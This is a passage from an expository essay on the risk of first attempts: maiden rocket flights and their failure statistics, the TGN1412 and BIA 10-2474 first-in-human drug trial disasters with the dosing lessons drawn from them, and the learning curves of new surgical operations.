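where n is the number of flights, all successful. Bayesian updating produces this formula if the starting estimate carries about as much weight as one flight. A single success then nearly halves the estimated risk, whereas Laplace's rule of succession cuts it by only a third, from 1/2 to 1/3.

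So the fall to 0.013 reflects more than repairs. Even if nobody had changed the rocket, ten successes would be evidence that it was reliable from the start. The low figure also depends heavily on the starting estimate. The classical bound from the previous section, which uses no such estimate, still allows a failure rate of 26% after ten straight successes.

### Credit for proven components

Many new rockets contain parts that have flown before. Cross and Vesely treat such parts as if the new rocket had already flown them successfully several times. In their example, the upper-stage engine had failed once on other rockets because of its design and had then worked many times, so they credit it with five successful flights. They give the same credit to the solid boosters, whose one past design failure engineers had corrected, and to the steering gear that had flown before. The first-stage engines,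 fairing, separation system and software are new and get no credit. The credits lower the failure probability from 0.134 to about 0.090, again calculated by multiplying the chances that each group of parts works. Most of the improvement comes from the upper-stage engines, and the new parts account for about four-fifths of the remaining risk.

The analyst can also give credit for a thorough test programme. An average programme gets no credit, which leaves the example rocket's chance of failure at 1 in 7.5. A programme that finds and corrects every hidden fault before launch counts as ten flights, which lowers the chance to 1 in 75. The analyst has to choose a value between these and justify it. That range is much wider than the statistical uncertainty in the historical record, so the forecast depends mostly on the analyst's judgement of how good the testing was.

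Cross and Vesely suggest combining the two kinds of estimate with the formula

p = (1 − f)p₀ + f·pₑ,

where p₀ is the risk assessment's figure for mature hardware, pₑ is the early-flight figure and f is the share of early risk that remains after credit. A new fairing has f = 1, and the upper-stage engine with five flights of credit has f = 0.12. If a risk assessment put the mature engine's failure probability at 0.1%, a hypothetical figure, the formula would give 0.88 × 0.1% + 0.12 × 2.03%, or about 0.33%.

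The credit assumes that a part will behave on the new rocket as it did on the old one. Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in 1996 because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American commercial launches, is stricter about this. Its draft guidance of August 2025, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, gives examples of changes big enough to make a rocket's earlier flights irrelevant or less relevant. One is combining stages and a guidance system that have all flown before, but never together.

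A fault in a shared part can also affect more than one rocket. Blue Origin's New Glenn and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan both use the BE-4 engine. CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* reports that after a New Glenn exploded on its launch pad in May 2026, investigators traced the explosion to an oxygen valve in a BE-4, and Blue Origin modified the engines on the next Vulcan. Sharing the engine exposed Vulcan to the same fault, but it also let engineers correct it before Vulcan flew again.

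### Why other counts are much higher

Other analysts have found that nearly half of new rockets fail on their first flight. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013), based on the firm's launch database, lists 22 brand-new rockets that first flew between 1990 and October 2013, of which 11 failed. Slingshot's later *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* uses the same database and reports 18 failures in 40 first flights from 2010 to March 2025.

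Of 29 new rockets that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002, 14 failed on that flight, according to The Space Review's *First flight facts*. The article counts a rocket as new if it does not derive directly from an existing one, though it may share some components. Experienced companies failed on 33% of these first flights (implying 6 of 18) and novices on 73% (implying 8 of 11).

| Count | What it includes | Failures |
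|---|---|---|
| Cross and Vesely | New or significantly modified rockets, experienced developers, first two flights, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 (10%) |
| The Space Review, experienced companies | Rockets not derived from existing ones, first flights, 1980–2002 | about 6 of 18 (33%) |
| The Space Review, novices | The same | about 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Seradata | Brand-new rockets, first flights, 1990–2013 | 11 of 22 (50%) |
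| Slingshot | New rockets, first flights, 2010–2025 | 18 of 40 (45%) |

Different definitions of "new" and differences in developers' experience explain most of the gap between 10% and 73% in the table. Cross and Vesely's 10% and The Space Review's 33% both describe experienced developers, so the difference between them probably comes mainly from the definition of "new". Nearly thirty of the models in Cross and Vesely's chart are versions of the American Delta rocket, and most of them shared a great deal of hardware with a Delta that had already flown. The rise from 33% to 73% comes from developers' inexperience, because both figures use the same definition of "new". The counts also cover different periods, and with samples as small as 11 the exact percentages mean little.

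An operator's experience may matter most when the engine is also new. In a worked example, the FAA counts 19 failures in 67 flights, taking the first two flights of new rockets by new operators. It then divides the operators into three groups by whether they had ever built a rocket and whether the engine was brand-new. Those who had never built a rocket and used a brand-new engine failed on 10 of 14 flights, while the other two groups failed on 4 of 27 and 5 of 26. The FAA concludes that only the first group is statistically distinct.

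A count also depends on how failure is defined. Slingshot counts the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6 in 2024 as a failure, although the rocket reached orbit and released several small satellites before its upper stage failed to restart. The chief executive of the German company Isar Aerospace called the first launch of its Spectrum rocket in March 2025 "a great success", even though the rocket was lost after about 30 seconds.

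Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, tried to correct the belief that most new rockets fail. He counted 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of each rocket family since Sputnik. Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn't the whole story*, replied that more than a third of the successful rockets were clearly derived from earlier designs, mostly missiles whose builders had already worked through their early failures. The Atlas A missile, for instance, took three tries before the Atlas B reached orbit on its first. Hill's point is sound, but he traced the origins of only the successes. Some of the failures, such as Thor-Able, also grew out of missiles, so we can't tell from his list how much it helps to start from an earlier design.

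### What the first flight reveals about the second

In Slingshot's count, the failure rate falls from 45% on first flights to 27% on second and 6% on third, then rises to 15% on fourth. None of the 12 fifth flights failed. The overall decline comes partly from reliability growth and partly from companies giving up. Only 26 of the 40 rockets had made a second flight, and several of the rest had failed on their first. Among novice companies, the failure rate drops to 33% on the third launch, and The Space Review suggests this is partly because many of them do not survive the second.

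In the combined Seradata and Slingshot tables, counting each rocket once, 3 of the 20 rockets that succeeded on their first flight failed on their second, compared with 10 of the 23 that failed on their first. (One of those ten is Japan's SS-520, whose second orbital attempt other records count as a success.) Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. A first success therefore probably indicates a more reliable rocket, but the 15% failure rate on the flight after a first success is still about five times the rate for all launches.

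Small samples can suggest trends that aren't there. In a 2013 article, Seradata reported that only 3 of the 10 brand-new rockets introduced since 2000 had failed on their first flight, and thought that new rockets were becoming more reliable. According to Slingshot's count, about half of the brand-new rockets introduced after that article failed on their first flight.

### The record up to 2026

Orbital launches have become very reliable overall. In 2025, 321 of 329 attempts reached orbit or came close, according to Aviation Week (2026), a failure rate of 2.4%. But 165 of those attempts used a single mature rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9, so the average is a poor guide to how often new rockets fail.

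In 2025, Isar's Spectrum, Australia's Eris and South Korea's HANBIT-Nano failed on their first flights, all built by companies that had never reached orbit. New Glenn and China's Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A reached orbit on theirs. Eight new designs first flew between January and November 2026, and at least six reached orbit, including Vikram-1 from the Indian company Skyroot, which had never reached orbit before. Behind the Black's *SpaceX yesterday completed one launch while China had two launch failures* reports that Galactic Energy lost the first Ceres-2, though it had launched its Ceres-1 more than twenty times.

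The much lower failure rate in 2026 could be due to chance. If the true rate were still Slingshot's 45%, eight flights would produce two or fewer failures about 22% of the time. Adding the new rockets of 2025 and 2026 to Slingshot's count leaves the overall failure rate a little above 40%.

Two rockets that succeeded on their first flights also failed within their first five. New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025 and again in November. On its third flight, in April 2026, an upper-stage engine produced too little thrust and the satellite was lost, according to the Associated Press' *Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket is grounded* (2026). Vulcan's first four flights delivered their payloads. Its fifth, on 15 November 2026, failed with 40 of Amazon's internet satellites aboard.

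Vulcan's maker, United Launch Alliance, is a highly experienced developer. According to *Rocket from Boeing-Lockheed firm fails mid-flight, destroys payload of Amazon satellites* (Roulette, 2026), the company had claimed a perfect record since its formation in 2006. Cross and Vesely's example rocket has an estimated failure probability of 1 in 35 after four successes, so a loss on such a rocket's fifth flight would be unlikely but not astonishing. Nozzle problems in Vulcan's solid boosters had marred two earlier flights, and engineers had spent nine months working on them. On the fifth flight, the boosters appeared to work normally, but a problem occurred later, while the upper stage was firing. In the days after the launch, investigators had not yet announced a cause.

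Under the FAA's draft guidance, an operator should reconsider its forecasting method after such a failure if the number of flights between the two latest failures is less than 1/(1.5P), where P is the failure probability that the method predicted. With a forecast of 8%, the threshold is about 8 flights, so two failures 5 flights apart would call for a review. The factor of 1.5 allows for bad luck. According to the same guidance, a rocket's real reliability is typically far lower than its designers aimed for, at least until the rocket is very mature.

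### Four first runs that worked

Some of the most complicated procedures ever attempted worked the first time. The usual examples are the first Space Shuttle flight, the Apollo 11 landing, the Curiosity rover's landing on Mars and the unfolding of the James Webb Space Telescope. In each case, engineers had tested nearly every part but could not try the whole procedure beforehand.

**STS-1, 1981.** Besides the glide tests and wind-tunnel work, engineers had fired the Shuttle's main engines on the ground for more than 100,000 seconds and fired full-size solid boosters on test stands. They could not test the assembled vehicle during ascent, or a winged spacecraft of that size returning from orbit. In addition to the unexpected pressure wave at ignition, the Shuttle lost 16 heat-shield tiles, and 148 more were damaged. At very high speed, its nose pitched up more strongly than engineers had predicted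 from wind-tunnel data. The body flap had to swing down about 16 degrees to hold the nose steady, instead of the expected 7 or so. The flap could move that far, but with much less margin than planned.

Before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969, NASA had tested almost everything in stages except the last few minutes of the descent and the launch from the lunar surface, which nobody could rehearse under real conditions. It had flown the Saturn V rocket five times, twice without a crew. It had flown the lunar module without a crew, then with a crew in Earth orbit, and finally on Apollo 10, when the module descended to about 15 kilometres above the Moon. Robotic landers had shown that the ground would bear the module's weight.

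During the descent, a badly configured radar gave the guidance computer needless work and set off a series of alarms. A few weeks earlier, controllers had wrongly called off a simulated landing because of a similar alarm. They then worked out which alarms they could safely ignore, so this time they continued. The computer was also steering towards a field of boulders, so Neil Armstrong flew on to find a clear spot. At touchdown, the instruments showed about 25 seconds of fuel left before he would have had to abort, though later analysis put the figure closer to 50 seconds. NASA attempted five more landings and all succeeded, but by the formula in the previous section, six successes rule out only failure rates above 39%.

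The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, weighed about 900 kilograms, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. Engineers designed a rocket-powered frame, the "sky crane", to hover above the surface and lower the rover on cords. They tested the parachute in a large wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet, fired the engines, practised the touchdown with a full-size model and ran thousands of computer simulations. They could not run the full sequence on Earth because its gravity is stronger and its atmosphere much thicker than those of Mars.

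Curiosity landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of its target area. The only known damage was to a wind sensor, probably from pebbles that the engines had thrown up. In 2014 and 2015, two parachutes larger than Curiosity's tore in high-altitude NASA tests, under loads that their designers had expected them to survive. Engineers realised that the usual ground tests did not reliably show how a parachute opens at supersonic speed. NASA therefore tested parachutes on rockets high above the Earth, starting with a copy of Curiosity's, before the Perseverance rover used the same landing system in 2021. The copy held, so the original had probably been strong enough, but engineers had less reason to be sure of that in 2012 than they thought.

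**Webb, 2021–2022.** The telescope was too large to launch unfolded, and NASA counted 344 items whose individual failure could have ended or crippled the mission. If those failures were independent, a 95% chance of success would require each item to fail no more than about once in 6,700 attempts. Engineers unfolded the full-size sunshield several times on the ground and tested the mirrors and instruments for about three months in a giant cold vacuum chamber. Ground tests found faults, including fasteners that came loose from the sunshield's covers after an acoustic test in 2018. But no chamber could hold the unfolded telescope, and on Earth cables had to support parts that would be weightless in space.

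All the release devices worked in flight. Controllers stopped once because some switches did not confirm that a sunshield cover had rolled back, but temperature and motion readings showed that it had. An accurate launch left enough fuel for more than 20 years, twice the goal. But a small meteoroid that struck one of Webb's mirror segments in May 2022 did more damage than pre-launch models had predicted. Counting the deployment as 344 separate successes does not make the evidence stronger. The rule of three then puts the average failure rate per item below about 0.9%, but at that rate all 344 items would work only 5% of the time. A single success gives the same weak lower bound on the reliability of the whole deployment.

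### Famous successes are not a sample

These four cases show that a complex procedure can work the first time. They also make it plausible that heavy spending on tests can push the failure rate well below that of an average new rocket, though in Webb's case it brought long delays and a total cost of about $10 billion. But they can't be used to estimate how far below, because a list of famous successes has a success rate of 100% whatever the true rate is.

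The bias is milder than it would be for small projects, because a failure on this scale would also have been famous. Day's list of first flights includes the Soviet N-1, a Moon rocket built to compete with the Saturn V. The N-1 failed on its first flight and on all three later ones. Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, also came from a capable team with a record of success.

Choosing cases by a rule that ignores the outcome gives a fairer sample. One such rule is to take the first crewed flight of every type of spacecraft that has carried people into orbit or beyond. The eleven types are Vostok, Mercury, Voskhod, Gemini, Soyuz, Apollo, the Shuttle, Shenzhou, Crew Dragon, Starliner and Orion. One of these flights, Soyuz 1 in 1967, killed its cosmonaut. Starliner reached the International Space Station in 2024, but after thruster failures and helium leaks NASA brought it back empty and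 sent its two astronauts home on another spacecraft. The other nine crews returned safely in the craft they had launched in. One fatal flight in eleven is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fatal failure rate of up to about 36%.

All of the eleven types except the Shuttle had flown without a crew first. Staged testing probably explains much of the good record, but it protects a crew only if officials act on the results. The Soviet programme attempted three uncrewed Soyuz flights before Soyuz 1. Two had serious faults and the rocket for the other caught fire on the launch pad, but officials still put Vladimir Komarov on Soyuz 1.

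## First use in humans: new drugs and new operations

The first use of a drug in a human always puts a person at risk, unlike the first flight of a rocket, which can be made without a crew. Developers test a new drug on animals and on cells in the laboratory, then give it to a small number of people in a *phase 1* trial. The participants are often healthy volunteers, who are paid but get no medical benefit. The trial shows what happens to the drug in the body and which doses people can tolerate. Later trials test whether the drug treats a disease in patients.

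Phase 1 trials rarely do serious harm. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) cites an industry body's count of 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 healthy volunteers from 1992 to 2000, or about 1 in 480. That count doesn't separate people who took a drug from those on placebo, so the working party used freedom-of-information law to get details of first-in-human trials from the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The agency described 49 approved trials in healthy volunteers. One had led to suspected serious reactions, and everyone who received the drug in that trial became critically ill. With one such trial in 49, the true rate could be as high as about 9% of trials, at 95% confidence.

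### The TGN1412 trial

The drug was TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing for rheumatoid arthritis, leukaemia and multiple sclerosis. It binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally also needs a signal through another receptor before it responds strongly, but TGN1412 could activate T cells largely by itself. In animals it had mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, and TeGenero hoped it would do the same in people.

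On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff started the first infusion at 8 a.m. and the others at ten-minute intervals, and each lasted three to six minutes. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) treated the six men in intensive care and describe their cases in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. The table combines this clinical report with the clock times that the Royal Statistical Society's working party published, matching the men by their doses and transfer times.

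| Infusion began | Given | Days in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | TGN1412 | 7 |
| 8:10 | Placebo | none |
| 8:20 | TGN1412 | 4 |
| 8:30 | TGN1412 | 11 |
| 8:40 | TGN1412 | 21 |
| 8:50 | TGN1412 | 5 |
| 9:00 | TGN1412 | 7 |
| 9:10 | Placebo | none |

Five of the six men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had pain in the lower back within about 95 minutes. Their blood pressure fell three and a half to nearly five hours after the infusions. The cause was a *cytokine storm*, a flood of the signalling proteins that immune cells use to start inflammation. The median level of one of these proteins, TNF-α, rose more than 600-fold in the first hour.

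Twelve hours after his infusion, one man needed a ventilator. Doctors feared that the others would too, and within four hours they had moved all of them to intensive care. The men's lungs filled with fluid, their kidneys began to fail and their blood stopped clotting normally. All six survived after treatment that included dialysis and high doses of steroids. The sickest man was left with dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes.

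The staff could hardly have recognized the danger from symptoms in time. The earliest recorded headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so the first man's headache could not have begun before about 8:50, when staff were starting the fifth of the six infusions of the drug. The two men who became most ill had already received theirs, at 8:30 and 8:40.

### Why the animal tests misled

TeGenero had tested the antibody on cynomolgus macaques, which seemed suitable because the relevant part of their CD28 receptor is identical to the human one and binds the antibody equally well. *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* (Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues, 2010) traced the different reactions to effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before. These cells carry CD28 in humans but lose it in macaques, so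 the antibody made them release the dangerous cytokines in the six men but had nothing to bind to on them in the monkeys.

Tests in rodents missed the reaction for a different reason. Laboratory mice and rats live in very clean conditions, so they meet few infections and do not develop effector memory cells, according to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*. Tests on human blood cells in a dish also missed it. Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016) explain that T cells need a weak background signal from contact with other cells before they respond to the antibody, and they lose this signal while they circulate in the blood. After the trial, some researchers reproduced the reaction by fixing the antibody to a plastic surface, and others by first packing the blood cells closely together for two days.

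The tests in monkeys, rodents and human cells all gave reassuring results, for different reasons. None included working human effector memory cells that could respond to the drug, so more tests of the same kinds would have increased confidence without adding much evidence.

There had been some reasons for doubt. CD28 is present on most human T cells, so the Royal Statistical Society's working party found it surprising that the antibody should act selectively on regulatory T cells, and thought the failure to investigate this might be the root cause of the disaster. The working party also noted that two cytokines, one of them inflammatory, had peaked in the monkeys' blood about two hours after the first dose. TeGenero's own documents mentioned the possibility of a cytokine storm, and the company had told the ethics committee that the risk was low.

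### The starting dose

The usual way to choose a first human dose starts with the *no observed adverse effect level*, the highest dose that causes no visible harm in animals. For TGN1412 in macaques, this was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. American guidance is to divide a macaque dose by about 3.1 to allow for the difference in body size, which gives 16 mg/kg, and then by at least 10 for safety, which gives at most 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero started much lower, at 0.1 mg/kg, a 500th of the dose the macaques had tolerated.

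The seemingly generous 500-fold margin depended on monkeys and humans responding in the same way. An animal that lacks the cells through which a drug does harm can tolerate an enormous dose, which makes the calculated margin enormous too. In this case, the margin was large partly because the drug had been tested in the wrong animal.

The alternative is the *minimum anticipated biological effect level*, or MABEL, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in a human, harmful or not. It draws on human cells as well as animals. Part of the calculation estimates how many of the target receptors the drug will occupy. In the simplest model,

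occupancy = C / (C + K),

where C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration at which it fills half the receptors. For TGN1412, K is roughly 2 nanomoles per litre. A 70-kilogram man who receives 0.1 mg/kg has 7 mg of antibody in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, or nearly 19 nanomoles per litre. The formula then gives an occupancy of about 90%. This was meant as a cautious first dose, but it was enough to fill nearly all the receptors. Later laboratory work likewise suggested that the dose had been close to the one that stimulates the immune system most.

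In an MHRA presentation, *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*, Breckenridge (2006) put the MABEL for TGN1412 at 0.005 mg/kg, a twentieth of the dose the men received. By the same formula, 0.005 mg/kg would have filled about a third of the receptors.

### The argument over dosing

The MHRA had approved a plan to treat all eight men within two hours, and its first investigation found that staff had followed that plan. The drug was uncontaminated and the dose was correct.

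But a working group of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences argued that researchers would usually treat one person and watch for an appropriate time before treating another. *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* (Mayor, 2006) reports the agency's response that the timing had seemed reasonable because the dose was so much lower than those used in animals, leaving a large safety margin. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, accused the agency of "covering its back" and said that anyone who had worked on clinical trials knew that the unexpected could happen.

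The critics had the better argument. Treating one man first would have protected the others even if the results in monkeys did not apply to humans. The planners used the low dose as a reason to skip the wait, but the low dose protected the men only if those results did apply, so both precautions came to depend on the same assumption.

Waiting between men would also have added little time. The plan called for four groups of eight, at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg, with at least 14 days of observation before each increase, so the trial would have lasted at least six weeks. Leaving five hours between men, long enough for the fall in blood pressure to appear, would have stretched each group's dosing to 35 hours. The planners did not know how quickly a reaction would appear, but even a full day between men would have added only a week per group. According to the working party, the regulator's view before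 its formal review was that the design was rather typical, so the weakness was not peculiar to TeGenero.

The government asked the Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials, chaired by the medical scientist Gordon Duff, what should change. The group's final report (2006) concluded that TeGenero's animal and laboratory studies had met the regulatory requirements of the time but had not predicted a safe dose for humans, and it made 22 recommendations. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group's interim report advised that the first dose of a drug like this one be given to a single person, with enough time for a reaction to appear before anyone else was treated. It also suggested that patients might be more suitable than healthy volunteers for trials of drugs that act on the immune system, that specialist centres should run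 the riskier trials, and that companies and regulators should share information about harmful reactions. The final report kept many of these proposals and put more emphasis on cautious dosing and independent expert advice.

In Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*, David Glover, a former chief medical officer of an antibody company, complained that the expert group had not overturned the MHRA's conclusion that nobody could have foreseen the reaction. He thought doctors should have expected it when they stimulated healthy immune systems. A Department of Health spokesperson replied that the group's purpose was to learn lessons, not to assign fault.

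### How the precautions work

Since TGN1412, cautious trials of novel drugs have started at or below the MABEL. If several methods give different starting doses, investigators usually take the lowest unless they have a good reason not to. But the trial then needs more steps to reach a useful dose. Getting from 0.005 to 0.1 mg/kg by doubling would take five increases.

One person then receives the drug before anyone else. Suppose six people will take it, each independently has a probability q of a severe reaction, and any reaction appears before the next dose. If all six take the drug together, the expected number harmed is 6q. If they take it one at a time and doctors stop at the first reaction, at most one person is harmed, so the expected number is the chance that at least one of the six would react, 1 − (1 − q)⁶. A common compromise is to treat one person first and then, if there is no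 reaction, the other five together. The expected number harmed is then q + (1 − q) × 5q.

| Chance of a severe reaction, q | Expected harmed: all six together | One first, then five together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.059 |

All six men who received TGN1412 reacted to it, so either cautious schedule would have harmed one man instead of six. But treating people one at a time offers almost no protection against a rare reaction, because probably no one in a group of six would have it under any schedule.

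The benefit disappears if the interval is too short. The Royal Statistical Society's working party used the term *proper interval* for a wait long enough for problems to emerge before the next person takes the drug. Industry guidance had suggested waiting at least until the drug reached its peak concentration or its greatest effect. The working party thought it safer, early in a trial, to wait until the concentration had fallen back to a low level.

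The planners must then decide how many people receive each dose and how many receive a placebo. TeGenero's application stated that its total of 32 people was "not based on a formal statistical assessment", and the working party could find no justification for dividing each group six to two. A placebo group adds little to the study of catastrophic reactions, because healthy people given saline almost never have them. It does help researchers judge whether the drug causes headaches and nausea, which are common without it. When researchers compare the average response of *a* people on the drug with that of *b* people on placebo, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/*a* + 1/*b*, which is 2/3 for a split of six to two and 1/2 for four to four. A split of three to three also gives 2/3, so TeGenero could have made this comparison with the same precision while exposing three men to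 the drug instead of six.

Randomising the order of doses can conflict with the need to wait between people who receive the drug. If 12 people, half of them on placebo, take their doses one at a time in random order, staff must leave a full interval after each of the first 11, because any two consecutive people might both be on the drug. If the same people take their doses in six pairs, with one person in each pair on the drug, five intervals are enough. Pairing makes the order easier to guess, since there are only 64 possible sequences instead of 924. For a dangerous new drug this is a minor drawback, because staff can recognise organ failure without blinding.

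The working party used the trial to show how little a standard significance test can capture. All six men on the drug reacted, and neither man on placebo did. If two of the eight were going to stay well whatever they received, the chance that these would be the two on placebo is 1 in 28, or 3.6%, modest evidence by the usual standards. Yet nobody doubts that the drug was responsible, because healthy people on placebo do not develop multiple organ failure, and the men fell ill in the same way at nearly the same interval after their infusions. With such background knowledge, a single failure can be close to conclusive.

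If the first group does well, the next receives a higher dose. Small increases limit how far a group can overshoot the dangerous level, but they require more groups and therefore more people. A stopping rule might end the trial at a fixed maximum dose, after a certain number of people develop particular symptoms, or when a blood test result crosses a threshold. A rule that relies on a blood test works only if staff see the result before giving the next dose. At Northwick Park, the plan was to take blood for cytokine tests one and four hours after each infusion and analyse it at an outside laboratory, so staff could not have used the results that day.

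The working party also recommended that sponsors and regulators separately grade each planned dose as low, medium or high risk, and that a high grade rule out healthy volunteers. It wanted trials with even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm run only in hospitals with full emergency facilities. Its other main concern was the lack of records. Before June 2006 the MHRA did not mark which phase 1 trials were first-in-human, and its databases of trials and of serious reactions shared no identifiers, so it could not easily calculate how often first human trials went wrong.

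### The same antibody at lower doses

TeGenero became insolvent, but another company, TheraMAB, took over the antibody and renamed it TAB08. Its researchers used the method of packing blood cells together to find the dose at which each type of cell responded. Regulatory T cells responded to much lower doses than the cells that had caused the storm did, which suggested that a small enough dose might have the effect TeGenero had wanted.

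Tyrsin and colleagues report that doses in a new trial in healthy volunteers began at a thousandth of the 2006 dose and rose gradually to 7 micrograms per kilogram. (The article prints these doses in milligrams, but its comparison with 2006 implies micrograms.) None of the volunteers released inflammatory cytokines. At the highest doses, all of them released IL-10, a cytokine typical of regulatory T cells. The researchers then treated 18 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Some had brief fevers, and most improved, but the trial had no blinded comparison group. Nearly all the article's authors worked for TheraMAB or advised it.

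The highest dose in the new trial with healthy volunteers was about a fourteenth of the 2006 dose and slightly above 5 micrograms per kilogram, the MABEL that Breckenridge had given for TGN1412. A trial that started at the MABEL would therefore probably have caused no cytokine storm in its first group. The safety of later groups would have depended on how soon the investigators recognised that they were approaching the dangerous level. *The return of the prodigal son and the extraordinary development route* (Kenter and Cohen, 2015) treats the original trial as an example of a sophisticated product destroyed by inadequate development.

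### When escalation fails

In January 2016, a drug killed a healthy volunteer in a trial in Rennes, France, even though researchers had raised the dose in steps. The drug, BIA 10-2474, came from the Portuguese company Bial, which hoped it would relieve pain. It blocks an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Other companies had already tested drugs against the same enzyme in people without serious harm.

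Before anyone took repeated daily doses of 50 mg of BIA 10-2474, 84 volunteers had taken the drug in single doses from 0.25 to 100 mg or in daily doses from 2.5 to 20 mg, and none had suffered a severe adverse event. In the next group, six people took 50 mg a day and two took a placebo. On the fifth day, one man on the drug fell ill and went to hospital. The other five took their sixth dose the next morning. The man who had fallen ill became brain-dead and later died, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms of varying severity. The doctors who treated them reported bleeding and other damage deep in the brain.

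If those 84 people had taken the drug under the same conditions as the last group, their results would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such reactions was below about 3.5%. But none of them had taken 50 mg repeatedly. The single doses of 100 mg were misleadingly reassuring because the harm appeared only after several days. A group on 20 mg a day would have taken 200 mg over its ten days, while the man who died had taken 250 mg in five.

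Nobody has established the cause. In 2017, researchers reported in *Science* that BIA 10-2474 also blocked several other enzymes that process fats in human cells, unlike a similar drug that had passed earlier trials safely. This is a plausible explanation, and it would mean that the good record of other drugs in the class was little evidence that this one was safe. A committee of the French medicines agency also criticised the increase from 20 to 50 mg, which was steeper than the doublings before it, and pointed out that much lower doses already blocked the target enzyme almost completely. Higher doses could therefore add little to the intended effect but could still increase any unintended ones.

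Starting one person a day might have reduced the harm. When the first man fell ill on his fifth day, the others would have taken at most four doses, which might have been too few to injure them. But the simplest way to do that was to stop dosing as soon as he went to hospital and find out what was wrong. French health inspectors faulted Biotrial, the company running the trial, for giving the next dose without first finding out.

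The European Medicines Agency issued guidance on first human trials in 2007, in response to TGN1412, and revised it in 2017. The new version covers the whole early programme, including repeated doses, rather than concentrating on the first dose. Developers must justify the highest dose as well as the lowest, and should normally stay within the range expected to have the desired effect. They should review the results of each group before starting the next. The minimum stopping rules require developers to halt dosing after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused. These changes address the decisions made in Rennes, but under any schedule a dose can still prove unsafe even though a lower one was safe.

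### New operations

Regulators approve drugs and many devices, but in most countries no comparable agency has to approve a new surgical technique that uses existing instruments before a surgeon tries it. The patient must consent, and some hospitals require approval from a committee. It is hard to say when an operation is new, because surgeons routinely adapt their methods to each patient.

In 2009, surgeons and research methodologists published the IDEAL framework in *The Lancet* to give surgical innovation some of the structure that drug trials have. The name stands for its five stages.

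| Stage | Who is involved | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | One or a few patients | Report the first cases, including failures |
| Development | A few surgeons and a small series of patients | Record every patient in order and every change to the technique |
| Exploration | More surgeons and hospitals | Agree what the operation consists of, track how surgeons learn it and prepare a trial |
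| Assessment | Many surgeons | Compare it with standard treatment, usually in a randomised trial |
| Long-term study | Everyone who has the operation | Use registries to find rare or late harms |

A later revision added a stage before the first patient, for work with simulators, animals or cadavers. The number of patients grows at each stage, much as a software company may release an update to a few users first. But surgeons can't reduce the risk by starting with a small part of an operation, as drug trials do by starting with a low dose, so the first patient faces the full risk. The framework is also voluntary, and an operation can become routine before anyone runs the assessment-stage trial.

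Keyhole surgery for early cervical cancer became common before any large randomised trial had shown that patients survived as long as they did after open surgery. The operation, a radical hysterectomy, removes the womb, the cervix and some surrounding tissue. Surgeons traditionally did it through a large cut in the abdomen. Keyhole versions caused less bleeding and let patients go home sooner, and by 2010–2013 they made up about half of the radical hysterectomies for early cervical cancer in one large American study.

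*Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (Ramirez and colleagues, 2018) reported such a trial, in which 631 women were randomly assigned to keyhole or open surgery. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the women in the keyhole group were alive without a return of the cancer, compared with 96.5% in the open-surgery group. Survival at three years was 93.8% and 99.0%, respectively. Each keyhole operation had looked like a success when the patient went home, and a surgeon who performed a few dozen could not have noticed the difference. The early evidence measured recovery from the operation, so it missed the cancers that came back years later.

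### The surgeon's learning curve

Some surgeons objected that the keyhole surgeons in the trial were not skilled enough. The same objection applies to almost any early trial of an operation. A rocket becomes more reliable as engineers correct its design, but an operation can become safer without any change to its design, because the surgeon gets better at it. *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995), a study of keyhole gallbladder removal by 55 surgeons, estimated that the chance of injuring the bile duct fell from 1.7% in a surgeon's first case to 0.17% in the fiftieth.

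An early trial can therefore compare beginners at the new operation with experts at the old one. Suppose the old operation has a complication rate of 2%, and the new one has a rate of 5% in each surgeon's first 20 cases and 1% afterwards. The new operation's complication rate would be two and a half times the old one's in a trial confined to those first cases, but half the old one's in a trial of practised surgeons. Both results would be correct, but the decision to adopt the new operation also depends on how many each surgeon will perform. A surgeon who performs 200 would cause 2.8 complications on average, against 4 with the old operation. One who performs only 50 would cause 1.3 instead of 1. The break-even point is 80 operations, so the new operation would reduce total complications only at hospitals where each surgeon performs more than that.

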